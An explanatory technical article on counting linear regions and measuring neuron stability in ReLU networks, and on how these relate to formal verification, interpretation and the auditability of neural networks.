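# Linear regions and neuron stability as measures of how auditable a neural network is

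## What are linear regions and stable neurons, and what would make a network auditable?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units apply the rectified linear function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Its input space divides into finitely many linear regions, and on each one the output is an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The number of regions is one measure of how complicated the function is. A neuron is stable over a given set of inputs if its ReLU either always passes its input through or always outputs zero on that set. The larger the share of stable neurons, the closer the network comes to a single affine function on those inputs. Researchers took up region counts to study what networks can represent, and neuron stability to speed up programs that prove properties of networks. Whether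 an outside examiner can use either measure to judge how hard a network will be to check depends on what checking means.

### Neurons, patterns and pieces

A neuron computes its pre-activation, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, and then applies ReLU. The neuron is on, or active, if its pre-activation is positive, and off otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs, and the last layer computes a weighted sum without applying ReLU.

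A network with one input and three neurons is enough to show everything that matters here:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x + 3)

We call the neurons A, B and C, in the order written. Their pre-activations change sign at x = −0.5, 0.5 and −3 respectively. The graph of f can bend only at these three breakpoints, which divide the x-axis into four intervals.

| Inputs | A | B | C | f(x) |
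|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −3 | off | off | off | 0 |
| −3 < x ≤ −0.5 | off | off | on | x + 3 |
| −0.5 < x ≤ 0.5 | on | off | on | 2x + 3.5 |
| x > 0.5 | on | on | on | 4.5 |

An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off for that input. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. Each row of the table describes one region.

Fixing the pattern makes the network linear because ReLU is its only nonlinear step. A neuron that is off contributes zero, and a neuron that is on passes on its pre-activation unchanged, so only sums remain. Between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, f(x) is (x + 0.5) + (x + 3). The same holds for deeper networks. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, its outputs are affine functions of the input, so the second layer's pre-activations are too, and so on up to the output. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025),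 in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through an example with inputs x and y and two layers of three neurons. If the first two neurons of each layer are on and the third is off, the activation region is the wedge where x > 0 and y > x, and the network computes −x there. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, give the general form as Tx + t for an input vector x. The matrix T is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero, and the vector t collects the biases in a similar way. Anyone with the weights can compute T and t for any input.

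With n neurons there are 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, though geometry rules many out. The example realises four of its eight. Three neurons in one layer with two inputs can realise at most seven, since three lines cut a plane into at most seven parts. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) built a toy network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four neurons, and counted 22 regions out of 64 conceivable patterns. Even so, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and Huchette and colleagues call direct inspection of every region prohibitive.

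In the example, the activation regions and the linear regions coincide. In general they can differ, because neighbouring activation regions can have the same affine function. The literature also contains several competing definitions of a linear region.

### Stability inside a box

An examiner often cares about the inputs near one particular input. The usual set is an input box, which contains every input that differs from the chosen one by at most epsilon in each coordinate. A neuron is stable on the box if it is either on for all inputs in the box or off for all of them, and unstable otherwise. The stable share is the fraction of the network's neurons that are stable on the box.

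The box around x = 1 with radius 0.2 is the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. In this box, the pre-activation of A runs from 1.3 to 1.7, that of B from 0.3 to 0.7 and that of C from 3.8 to 4.2, so all three neurons are stable and f equals 4.5 throughout. If the box is centered at x = 0.5 with the same radius, A and C stay on, but the pre-activation of B runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so B is unstable and the stable share falls to two thirds. Two linear regions meet inside this box, with f(x) = 2x + 3.5 on the left of the breakpoint and f(x) = 4.5 on the right.

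The same holds for larger networks. If every neuron is stable, the whole box lies in one activation region and the network is a single affine function there. If u neurons are unstable, at most 2ᵘ activation patterns can occur in the box, and often far fewer do. Stability therefore depends on the set of inputs as well as the network, so B can't be called stable or unstable on its own. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines stability relative to the inputs that a property concerns, and the program it describes exploits the fact that a neuron may be unstable on that whole set but stable on parts of it.

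### The verification query

A verification query is the question of whether a network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. The property might be that a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft never gives a certain kind of advice in a certain kind of encounter. The standard case in research is the local robustness of a classifier, which computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The classifier is robust if its prediction stays the same throughout an input box. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) express this as minimising the margin over the box, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the minimum is positive, the network is robust there. If it is negative, the box contains an adversarial example,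 a slightly altered input that the network misclassifies.

Adding a threshold turns the three-neuron network into a classifier that predicts "high" when f(x) exceeds 4 and "low" otherwise. At x = 0.5 the output is 4.5, so the prediction is "high" with a margin of 0.5. Over the box of radius 0.2, the smallest output is 4.1, at the left edge, so the prediction stays "high" throughout. Over a box of radius 0.3, the prediction changes to "low" at x = 0.2, where the output is 3.9.

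A verifier is a program that tries to settle such queries by proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier replaces the behaviour of some neurons with a simpler over-approximation, called a relaxation, and uses it to compute bounds on the output quickly. Whatever it proves is true, but it may fail to prove a property that holds. In practice, a verifier can therefore return three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for inconclusive.

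The box around 0.5 shows how the inconclusive answer arises. Suppose an incomplete verifier treats the stable neurons A and C exactly, but uses only the fact that B's output lies between 0 and 0.2. Then f(x) is 2x + 3.5 minus something between 0 and 0.4, and the best lower bound is 3.7. This is below the threshold of 4, so the verifier can't prove the property even though it is true. A complete verifier can split the problem into two cases. With B off, f(x) = 2x + 3.5, which is at least 4.1 on that part of the box. With B on, f(x) = 4.5. Both values are above 4, which proves the property. Branch and bound, the search behind the leading complete verifiers, repeats this kind of split many times. A better relaxation would have made the split unnecessary. On this box the output of B never exceeds (x − 0.3)/2, so f(x) ≥ x + 3.8, which gives a lower bound of 4.1. The box around x = 1 requires neither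 relaxation nor splitting.

Such queries become hard to decide for large networks because the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For complete verifiers, the worst-case running time is exponential in the number of unstable neurons, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), while incomplete verifiers commonly fail more often as the network gets deeper or the box wider. Every practical use of a verifier therefore comes with a time limit. In the 2025 edition of the field's annual competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), each instance consisted of a property, a network and a timeout. A tool earned 10 points for a correct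 proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

A proof of local robustness covers only the box around one input. A network's designer would like to know whether robustness holds around every relevant input, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that verifiers of this global property do not scale to the networks that local verifiers can handle. The common substitute is to verify the boxes around the inputs in a test set. This allows a comparison between networks but guarantees nothing about unchecked boxes.

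### Auditability in two parts

The governance literature defines auditability broadly. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes it as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its lifecycle. This includes documentation, access to logs and the traceability of data. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is whether information about the system is available, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Most of what this definition covers, such as whether a company kept its records in order, can't be determined by counting linear regions or by any other measurement of the weights.

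The two measures suit a narrower sense of auditability, which is how much an examiner with access to the weights can establish about a network's behaviour for a given effort. Effort is part of the definition because an audit's success depends on which resources the examiner has and how much of each. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to audit other models and varied what each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Data and compute mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to some other input as the real one. Calling a network auditable is therefore not very informative without naming the task and the budget. These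 auditors produced statistical estimates, but an examiner who has the weights can also try to prove things about the network's behaviour or to understand it, and these two goals need separate measures.

Auditability by formal proof can be measured by running a verifier on a fixed set of queries, with a fixed machine and time limit, and recording the time it spends and the fraction of properties it proves in time (the verified share). *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the fraction of test inputs on which a network is robust from the fraction on which a verifier can prove it within the time limit. A network may score high on the first and low on the second simply because verification is slow. A low verified share can therefore mean that the network is fragile or that it is merely hard to check,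 and only the second is a defect of auditability. Counterexamples help distinguish the two, because finding one settles the query by showing that the property is false.

**Interpretation.** The question here is how short and how faithful an account of the network an interpreter can give, where faithfulness is how closely the account matches what the network does. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) sought interpretations that are exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs receive similar interpretations. Their method, OpenBox, returns the affine function of the region containing the input, so it is exact everywhere and perfectly consistent within a region. Exactness is easy to achieve if length does not matter, because the raw weights are also an exact account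 of the network. The four formulas in the table above are both exact and short, but a similar table with a billion rows would be exact and too long to use.

A verifier may prove a property by working through a million cases that no person will ever read, while an illuminating interpretation may prove nothing. Still, there is some evidence that proof and interpretation are linked. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers (the architecture behind language models) to output the largest of four numbers, worked out how they did it, and used that understanding to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Running a model on every possible input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave the true average accuracy, 0.9992. A proof that used the model's division into separate paths needed about 2²⁵ operations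 and guaranteed 0.953. Proofs that relied more on the interpretation needed about 2²¹, and the best of these guaranteed only about 0.70. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The guarantees weakened because the interpretation left small errors unexplained, and a proof must assume that such errors combine in the worst possible way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. However, these were toy models for a single task and contained no ReLU neurons, so the result bears on how proof and interpretation relate, but not on region counts or neuron stability.

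### Why the two measures look promising

Stable neurons make a network easier to verify because only unstable neurons can require the verifier to split the problem into cases. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 require branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all require it. Having fewer linear regions inside a box also leaves fewer affine functions to check, and when there is only one, the query becomes an easy linear problem.

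Linear regions are appealing for interpretation because each has its own exact formula. Fewer regions would mean a shorter list of formulas, and each formula would cover more inputs if the regions were larger. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) argues that sparse weights make a ReLU network more interpretable because they lead it to divide its input space into fewer segments. In the paper's two-dimensional example, a little over ten non-trivial linear models remained. However, Sudjianto and colleagues found that overparameterised networks tend to have regions that hold a single training example, or examples of a single class, so the exact formula for such a region describes almost no data.

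All this is a hypothesis, and it could fail. An unstable neuron does no harm when the margin is wide. With a threshold of 3 instead of 4, the crude bound of 3.7 settles the query around x = 0.5 at once, even if B stays unstable. Having few regions may also not make a network easy to interpret. Even if a single region covers every image of interest, an image classifier's linear formula has a coefficient for every pixel, which is too many for a short account.

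The number of linear regions over the whole input space is a global property of the network, while the patterns and the stable share inside a box are local and change with the box. Adding a fourth neuron, ReLU(x − 100), to the example gives the network five linear regions, but the query around x = 0.5 is no harder because the new neuron is off throughout the box. The stable share there rises from two thirds to three quarters, and the number of unstable neurons stays at one. If we instead keep the original network and widen the box around 0.5 to a radius of 4, all three neurons become unstable and the box overlaps all four regions.

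## Can the linear regions of a network be counted exactly?

A computer can count the linear regions of a small network exactly, but the count depends on how "region" is defined. Researchers use at least six definitions, which can give different totals for the same network. The computation grows so quickly with network size that recent complete counts cover only networks of up to a few dozen neurons.

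### Six definitions

Stargalla and colleagues collected and compared the definitions in the literature. The table applies each definition to their network that produced the wedge in the previous section. The network has two inputs and six neurons and computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

| Count | Name | What counts as one region | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
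| R2 | Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension (in the plane, one that has an area) | 5 |
| R3 | Convex region | One piece of the smallest possible division of the input space into convex, flat-sided pieces with an affine function on each | 4 |
| R4 | Open connected region | A connected open set on which the function is affine, made as large as possible | 3 |
| R5 | Closed connected region | The same with a closed set of full dimension, so that its boundary belongs to it | 3 |
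| R6 | Affine region | All inputs on which the network computes one particular affine function, connected or not, provided that they have full dimension | 3 |

Two of the seven activation regions are only rays, the left and right halves of the x-axis, on which several pre-activations are zero. Leaving them out gives five regions. Three of these compute the same function, −y: the two lower quadrants and the wedge between the positive x-axis and the line y = x. Together they form one area with an angle of 225 degrees at the origin. A convex area can't have an angle above 180 degrees, so a division into convex pieces must cut this one in two, for example along the lower half of the y-axis, and R3 is four. The remaining definitions don't require convexity and give three regions, one for each of the functions 0, −x and −y.

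R4, R5 and R6 agree here but can differ. The function ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) is zero for x ≤ 0 and for x ≥ 2, and in between it rises to 1 and falls back to 0. The two zero pieces are separate connected regions but a single affine region, so R5 is four and R6 is three. The choice between open and closed sets matters when two regions touch at a point. The function max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is zero on two opposite quadrants that meet only at the origin. R4 is six because the quadrants are separate as open sets, and R5 is five because they are connected through the origin as closed sets.

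For every network, R6 ≤ R5 ≤ R4 ≤ R3 ≤ R2 ≤ R1, and each inequality can be strict.

The most important difference for an auditor is between R2 and R3. R1 and R2 count activation regions, which depend on the weights, whereas R3 to R6 count affine regions, which depend only on the function the network computes and so are the same for any two networks with identical behaviour. If we add the neuron ReLU(x − 7) to the three-neuron network of the previous section and give it an output weight of zero, the function does not change and R3 to R6 stay at four. R1 and R2 rise to five, and adding more idle neurons can raise them without limit. The function-based counts constrain one another more tightly. For instance, R3 is at most the factorial of R6.

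Mixing up the definitions has led to errors. Stargalla and colleagues point out that an algorithm published by Wang in 2022, meant to find closed connected regions, does not produce them, though a small change makes it count open connected regions. They recommend no single definition and ask authors to state which one they use. For auditing, the choice depends on the purpose. A verifier splits cases by the states of neurons, so counts under R1 and R2 are closer to its workload. An interpreter who wants to list the network's formulas needs R6, or R4 if each separate place where a formula applies should be listed separately.

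### How many regions could a network have?

Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between on and off at a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three, and a flat surface of the corresponding kind in higher dimensions. Counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer thus means counting the pieces into which n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space. There are at most

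C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this formula from Zaslavsky (1975). The hyperplanes attain the maximum whenever they are in general position, which means roughly that nudging them slightly would not change the count. Eight neurons and four inputs give 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163 regions, out of 256 conceivable patterns.

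Trained weights are almost always in general position, so a single layer usually has the maximum number of regions. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained networks of this size on artificial clustering problems and found 163 regions every time. In that case, the number of regions over the whole input space depends only on the architecture, so an auditor can't use it to find out what the network learned.

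Depth changes this. Within any one region of the first layer, the second layer's neurons also switch at flat surfaces, but these surfaces bend where they cross into the next region, because a first-layer neuron has changed state there. The second layer can therefore cut up each region of the first in a different way, and the counts can multiply. Montúfar, Pascanu, Cho and Bengio put numbers on this in 2014. Their upper bound was simply 2ᴺ for N neurons. Their lower bound showed how much depth can achieve. If the input has n₀ dimensions and the L hidden layers have n₁, …, n_L neurons, with at least n₀ in each, then some choice of weights produces at least

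(⌊n₁/n₀⌋ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/n₀⌋)^n₀ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For networks with a single input, Serra and colleagues found the exact maximum. It is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1), provided that every layer has at least three neurons. Four layers of eight neurons can thus divide a line into 9⁴ = 6,561 intervals, while one layer with the same 32 neurons can manage only 33.

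For networks with more than one input, Serra and colleagues tightened the upper bound by tracking how many of the input's dimensions remain after each layer. Sudjianto and colleagues, for example, built a toy network with two inputs and layers of two and four neurons. The first layer's two lines cut the plane into at most four regions. In the region where both neurons are on, the second layer receives two independent numbers, and its four neurons can cut the region into at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 parts. In each of the two regions where only one neuron is on, the second layer receives only one independent number, and four neurons can cut a line into at most five parts. Where both neurons are off, the second layer receives a constant and cannot divide the region further. The total is 11 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 22, which is the number Sudjianto and colleagues counted. An earlier bound, which ignored the lost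 dimensions, gives 44.

In general, the bound is the sum of the products C(n₁, j₁) × … × C(n_L, j_L) over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L such that each j_l is at most n₀, at most n_l, and at most n_k − j_k for every earlier layer k. A narrow early layer therefore limits every layer after it. Depth can also reduce the maximum number of regions. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, as is common with images, a single layer of N neurons can realise all 2ᴺ patterns, and splitting the same neurons into several layers of equal width lowers the maximum. For 22 neurons with a 784-pixel input, one layer can reach 4,194,304 regions, but two layers of 11 can have at most 2,449,868.

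None of these figures is the actual number of regions in a particular deep network. The next table compares them with Gaines and Bi's counts for trained networks with four inputs and eight neurons per layer. The two right-hand columns follow from the 2014 lower bound and Serra and colleagues' upper bound.

| Hidden layers | Average in trained networks | Some weights reach at least | No weights exceed |
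|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 163 | 163 |
| 2 | 2,245 | 2,608 | 26,569 |
| 3 | 9,341 | 41,728 | 4,330,747 |
| 4 | 35,767 | 667,648 | 705,911,761 |

With four layers, the true maximum number of regions is at least 18 times the average for trained networks and could be nearly 20,000 times that average. Setting all the weights to zero leaves a single region. Trained networks of the same shape can also differ widely. For trained networks with five inputs and four layers of four neurons, Gaines and Bi report an average of 1,207 regions with a standard deviation of 1,154. Because the maximum describes only what an architecture can produce, an auditor has to count the regions for the particular weights being audited.

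### Why counting is hard

The complexity class #P consists of problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle, where any one solution can be checked fast, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the input. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in #P.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions. They start from the problem of counting the pieces into which a set of hyperplanes through the origin cuts space, which was already known to be #P-hard. They pick a point that lies on none of the hyperplanes, assign one neuron to each hyperplane so that every neuron is on at that point, and add up the neurons' outputs. Each piece then has its own activation pattern, and the proof shows that no two pieces share an affine function, so all six counts equal the number of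 pieces. A fast algorithm for counting regions would therefore also count the pieces quickly.

The hyperplane problem is hard because it includes a hard graph problem as a special case. In a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3, each edge corresponds to the plane on which the coordinates of its two ends are equal. The three planes x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and x₁ = x₃ divide space into six pieces, one for each ordering of the three coordinates. These pieces match the six ways of putting arrows on the triangle's edges without creating a directed loop. For general graphs, counting such arrangements of arrows is #P-complete. Three planes in general position would make eight pieces instead of six, and the hard instances are likewise those in which hyperplanes meet in special ways and the simple formula fails. Under standard assumptions, the theorem rules out a fast method that works for every network with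 one hidden layer, but it does not imply that the regions of a typical trained layer are hard to count.

It is easy to check whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region, that is, whether its function bends anywhere. Only neurons that share a hyperplane can cancel each other's bends, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so it is enough to group the neurons by hyperplane and check whether the bends in each group cancel.

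With two hidden layers, the same question becomes NP-complete for R3 to R6. The proof constructs a network from an instance of SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of several conditions to hold, as in "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, a first-layer neuron computes a penalty, ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up xⱼ for every condition "xⱼ is true" in the clause and 1 − xⱼ for every condition "xⱼ is false". When every input is 0 or 1, the penalty is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not.

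The difficulty is that inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. Four clauses can exclude all four assignments to two variables, and yet every penalty is zero at the point (½, ½). The construction therefore includes a function T(x) that is zero when every input is 0 or 1 and negative everywhere else. The complete network computes

f(x) = ReLU(T(x) + ε − the sum of the penalties), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

At an assignment that satisfies the formula, T and the penalties are zero, so f equals ε. If an assignment violates a clause, that clause's penalty is at least ε throughout the box of radius ε around the assignment, so f is zero there. Outside all these boxes, T is at most −ε, so f is zero there too. The network therefore has one linear region if no assignment satisfies the formula, because f is zero everywhere, and at least two regions otherwise. For example, the only solution to "x₁ is false, and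 x₁ or x₂ is true" is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. With ε = 1/3, f reaches 1/3 at the point (0, 1) and is zero outside the box of radius 1/3 around it.

The network needs 4n neurons plus one per clause in the first layer, and one neuron in the second. Because the network is this small, a fast test for a second region would also solve SAT quickly. Asking whether f ever exceeds zero is also a verification query, so the construction is relevant to verification too. For R1 and R2, deciding whether there is a second region is trivial, since any nonzero weight in the first layer creates a second activation region.

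A corollary concerns checking whether two networks compute the same function, which an auditor might need to do to compare the network a developer submitted with the one in use. The two compute the same function if their difference, itself a ReLU network, is zero everywhere. A fast method exists for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more, the problem is coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether the networks differ is NP-complete.

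Even approximating the number of regions is hard in the worst case. With a third hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues modify the construction so that each satisfying assignment of a formula with n variables creates exactly 2ⁿ open connected regions of its own. A formula with k satisfying assignments then yields 1 + k × 2ⁿ regions. For ten variables, the network has one region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 1,025 otherwise. An estimate accurate enough to separate these two cases could be used to decide SAT, so approximating R3, R4, R5 or R6 within a factor of 2ⁿ + 1 is NP-hard. For two hidden layers, they prove a slightly weaker result by placing many copies of the network side by side, each with its own inputs, so that the number of regions is either one or exponential in the number of copies. The hard cases in both constructions include networks with a single region, so regions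 can be hard to count even when there are few. Whether a fast approximation exists for one hidden layer is an open question.

R1, R2 and R6 can all be computed in polynomial space, though the algorithms take exponential time. For R1 or R2, a program can run through all 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, use linear programming (the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints) to test whether each has a region, and keep only a running total. For R6, different patterns can have the same affine function, and a list of all the functions found so far could be exponentially long. The program instead runs through every affine function whose coefficients are small enough to occur, and searches the patterns afresh for each one. Stargalla and colleagues do not know of any algorithm for R3 that is certain to finish, since there are infinitely many ways to divide a space into convex pieces.

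### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Stargalla and colleagues also showed that, for networks with n inputs and two or more hidden layers, no algorithm finds R3, R4, R5 or R6 in time 2^o(n), meaning 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with three conditions per clause) needs time 2^(cn) on problems with n variables.

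The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a faster algorithm that one of their AI models had found. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The lower bound for region counting is therefore no longer supported.

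The bound may still be true. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The new algorithms also do not provide a method for counting regions. Deciding whether a network has more than one region is in NP, so the problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but such translations can add so many variables that the gain disappears. Fortnow gives this as the reason the result brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results still stand because they never relied on the hypothesis. They show that fast counting would make every problem in NP easy.

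In practice nothing changes. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

### How enumeration works

Trying all 2ᴺ patterns wastes nearly all the effort on patterns that never occur. A better method starts from one region and moves to its neighbours. In the three-neuron example, the input x = 1 turns all three neurons on. Its region is where x > −0.5 (from A), x > 0.5 (from B) and x > −3 (from C). Only B's condition is a real border, because the other two follow from it. Switching B off therefore gives the pattern of the neighbouring region, −0.5 < x ≤ 0.5, whose borders belong to A and B. Crossing A's border leads to the next region, and crossing C's leads to the last. The search then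 stops because there are no new neighbours to visit.

Gaines and Bi use the same procedure in higher dimensions. For each region, they solve one linear program per neuron to determine whether that neuron's condition is a border or follows from the others. Every border leads to a neighbour whose pattern differs in one neuron, and the algorithm queues any new pattern. They also prove that, for almost all weights, a region of a network with d inputs has on average at most 2d neighbours, however large the network is. Most of the linear programs therefore only confirm that a neuron's condition is not a border. The method counts proper activation regions, R2. Merging regions that have the same affine function and share a border of full dimension then gives R4. Stargalla and colleagues propose the same correction for Wang's algorithm.

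The walk can also be restricted to the regions relevant to a question. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses this restricted walk on networks that serve as barrier certificates, which are functions intended to prove that a controlled system never moves from a safe state to an unsafe one. The paper proves that its search finds all the relevant regions if the boundary of the certified set is connected. Otherwise, the walk could miss a separate part of the boundary.

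Another approach lists the regions of the first layer, divides each one using the second layer's neurons, and continues layer by layer to the last hidden layer. Each region lies within a single region of the previous layer, so different branches can run on different processors. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a framework for proving that controlled systems stay near their equilibrium, enumerates regions in this way and then solves a separate optimisation problem on each. In its experiments, this was considerably faster than reasoning about the whole network at once.

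*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a running time for layer-by-layer enumeration. If every hidden layer has n neurons, the time is a polynomial multiplied by n raised to the product of the number of hidden layers and the number of inputs. Doubling the number of inputs therefore increases the exponent as much as doubling the number of hidden layers. For 100 neurons per layer, two hidden layers and two inputs, the main factor is 100⁴, or a hundred million. With three hidden layers and ten inputs, it is 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰.

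Serra and colleagues instead counted the regions with an optimisation solver. They described the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron has a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints tie z to the neuron's pre-activation, so each permitted combination of zeros and ones corresponds to an activation pattern that some input produces. A solver normally stops once it has found the best solution, but here it continues through the same search tree until it has found every permitted combination. An input exactly on a border between regions would fit two patterns, so the program also maximises the smallest output among the active neurons and counts only patterns for which this value is positive.

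The constraints require a limit on how large each pre-activation can get, so the method requires a bounded set of inputs. Images meet this requirement because every pixel value has a minimum and a maximum. Serra and colleagues used the method to count all the regions within those limits for networks with 22 neurons in two hidden layers, trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. These were the first exact counts of this kind for trained networks. According to Stargalla and colleagues, the program counts activation regions (R1).

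A third family of methods works with formulas. Every ReLU network with one output is the difference of two functions, each the maximum of a finite list of affine functions. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (Lezeau, Walker and colleagues, 2024) starts from this representation. Each maximum divides the input space according to which entry in its list is largest. Overlaying the two divisions gives pieces on which the network is affine, and joining connected pieces with the same function gives the linear regions as explicit shapes. If the lists have s and t entries, there are at most s × t regions. The result matches the open connected regions, R4, with their boundaries added. The paper also derives a radius at which a box around the origin is certain to touch every region. In principle, this lets a method for bounded inputs count the regions of the whole space,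 although computing the radius exactly can itself take a lot of computation.

### How far exact counts reach

The largest networks for which Gaines and Bi found every region had five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, and averaged about 5 million regions. At one linear program per neuron and region, a network with these 64 neurons requires about 320 million linear programs. With 128 neurons, they gave up on a complete count. They stopped the search at 8 million regions both for a network that predicts Californian house prices from eight inputs and for the last two hidden layers of an image classifier, treated as a network with ten inputs. A search that stops early proves that there are at least as many regions as it found, but gives no upper limit.

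Rounding errors can also make the counts slightly inexact. For one layer of 16 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 6,885 regions, while the reported average is 6,884.87. Networks of this kind should all have the same number of regions, so a few of the searches probably missed one. Gaines and Bi loosen each condition slightly when testing it to make such errors rarer.

Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms designed for networks trained by gradient descent, because there is evidence that such networks have fewer regions than the theory allows. Restricting the inputs also makes the task smaller. Huchette and colleagues describe methods that count regions only along a line, or in a flat subspace through chosen data points. These counts can be exact for that line or subspace but, like estimates from sampled inputs, they leave the rest of the input space unexamined.

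Restricting the count to an input box is more useful, because the number of unstable neurons can then matter more than the size of the network. With ten unstable neurons, there are at most 1,024 activation patterns to test, each requiring one or a few linear programs, even if the network has thousands of neurons.

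## How many regions do trained networks have, and what changes the number?

After ordinary training, a network has roughly as many linear regions as it had when its weights were random, which is far fewer than its architecture allows. Very long training can leave fewer region boundaries near the data. Counting every region is infeasible beyond a few dozen neurons, so most evidence comes from methods that cover only part of the input space: a line, a set of samples, a flat slice, or the neighbourhoods of data points.

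### Counting along a line

The simplest method is to move in a straight line from one input to another and count how often the activation pattern changes. Activation regions are convex, so the line enters each one at most once, and the number of changes plus one is the number of regions it crosses. A curve can leave a region and come back, so the same count along a curve can exceed the number of different regions. Checking the pattern at evenly spaced points is quick but misses any region that the line enters and leaves between two neighbouring points.

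Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, close this gap with an algorithm called ExactLine. Their example is a network that scores loan applicants with two neurons, whose pre-activations are −1.7a + m + 3 and 2a − 1.3m + 3 for an applicant of age a who earns m thousand dollars a year. Along the straight line from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000, the first pre-activation rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero a third of the way along. The second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero two thirds of the way along, so the line has three pieces. In a deeper network, each piece is still a straight segment when it reaches the second layer, so the algorithm repeats the calculation on each piece, layer by layer, through the last layer.

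With l layers of d neurons, the number of pieces along the line can grow in proportion to dˡ. In practice most neurons never change state along the line, and ExactLine often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran it on three convolutional networks, which reuse a small set of weights at many positions in an image. The networks classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The line from an all-black image to a test image had about 2,600 pieces on average in the smallest network and about 14,000 in the largest.

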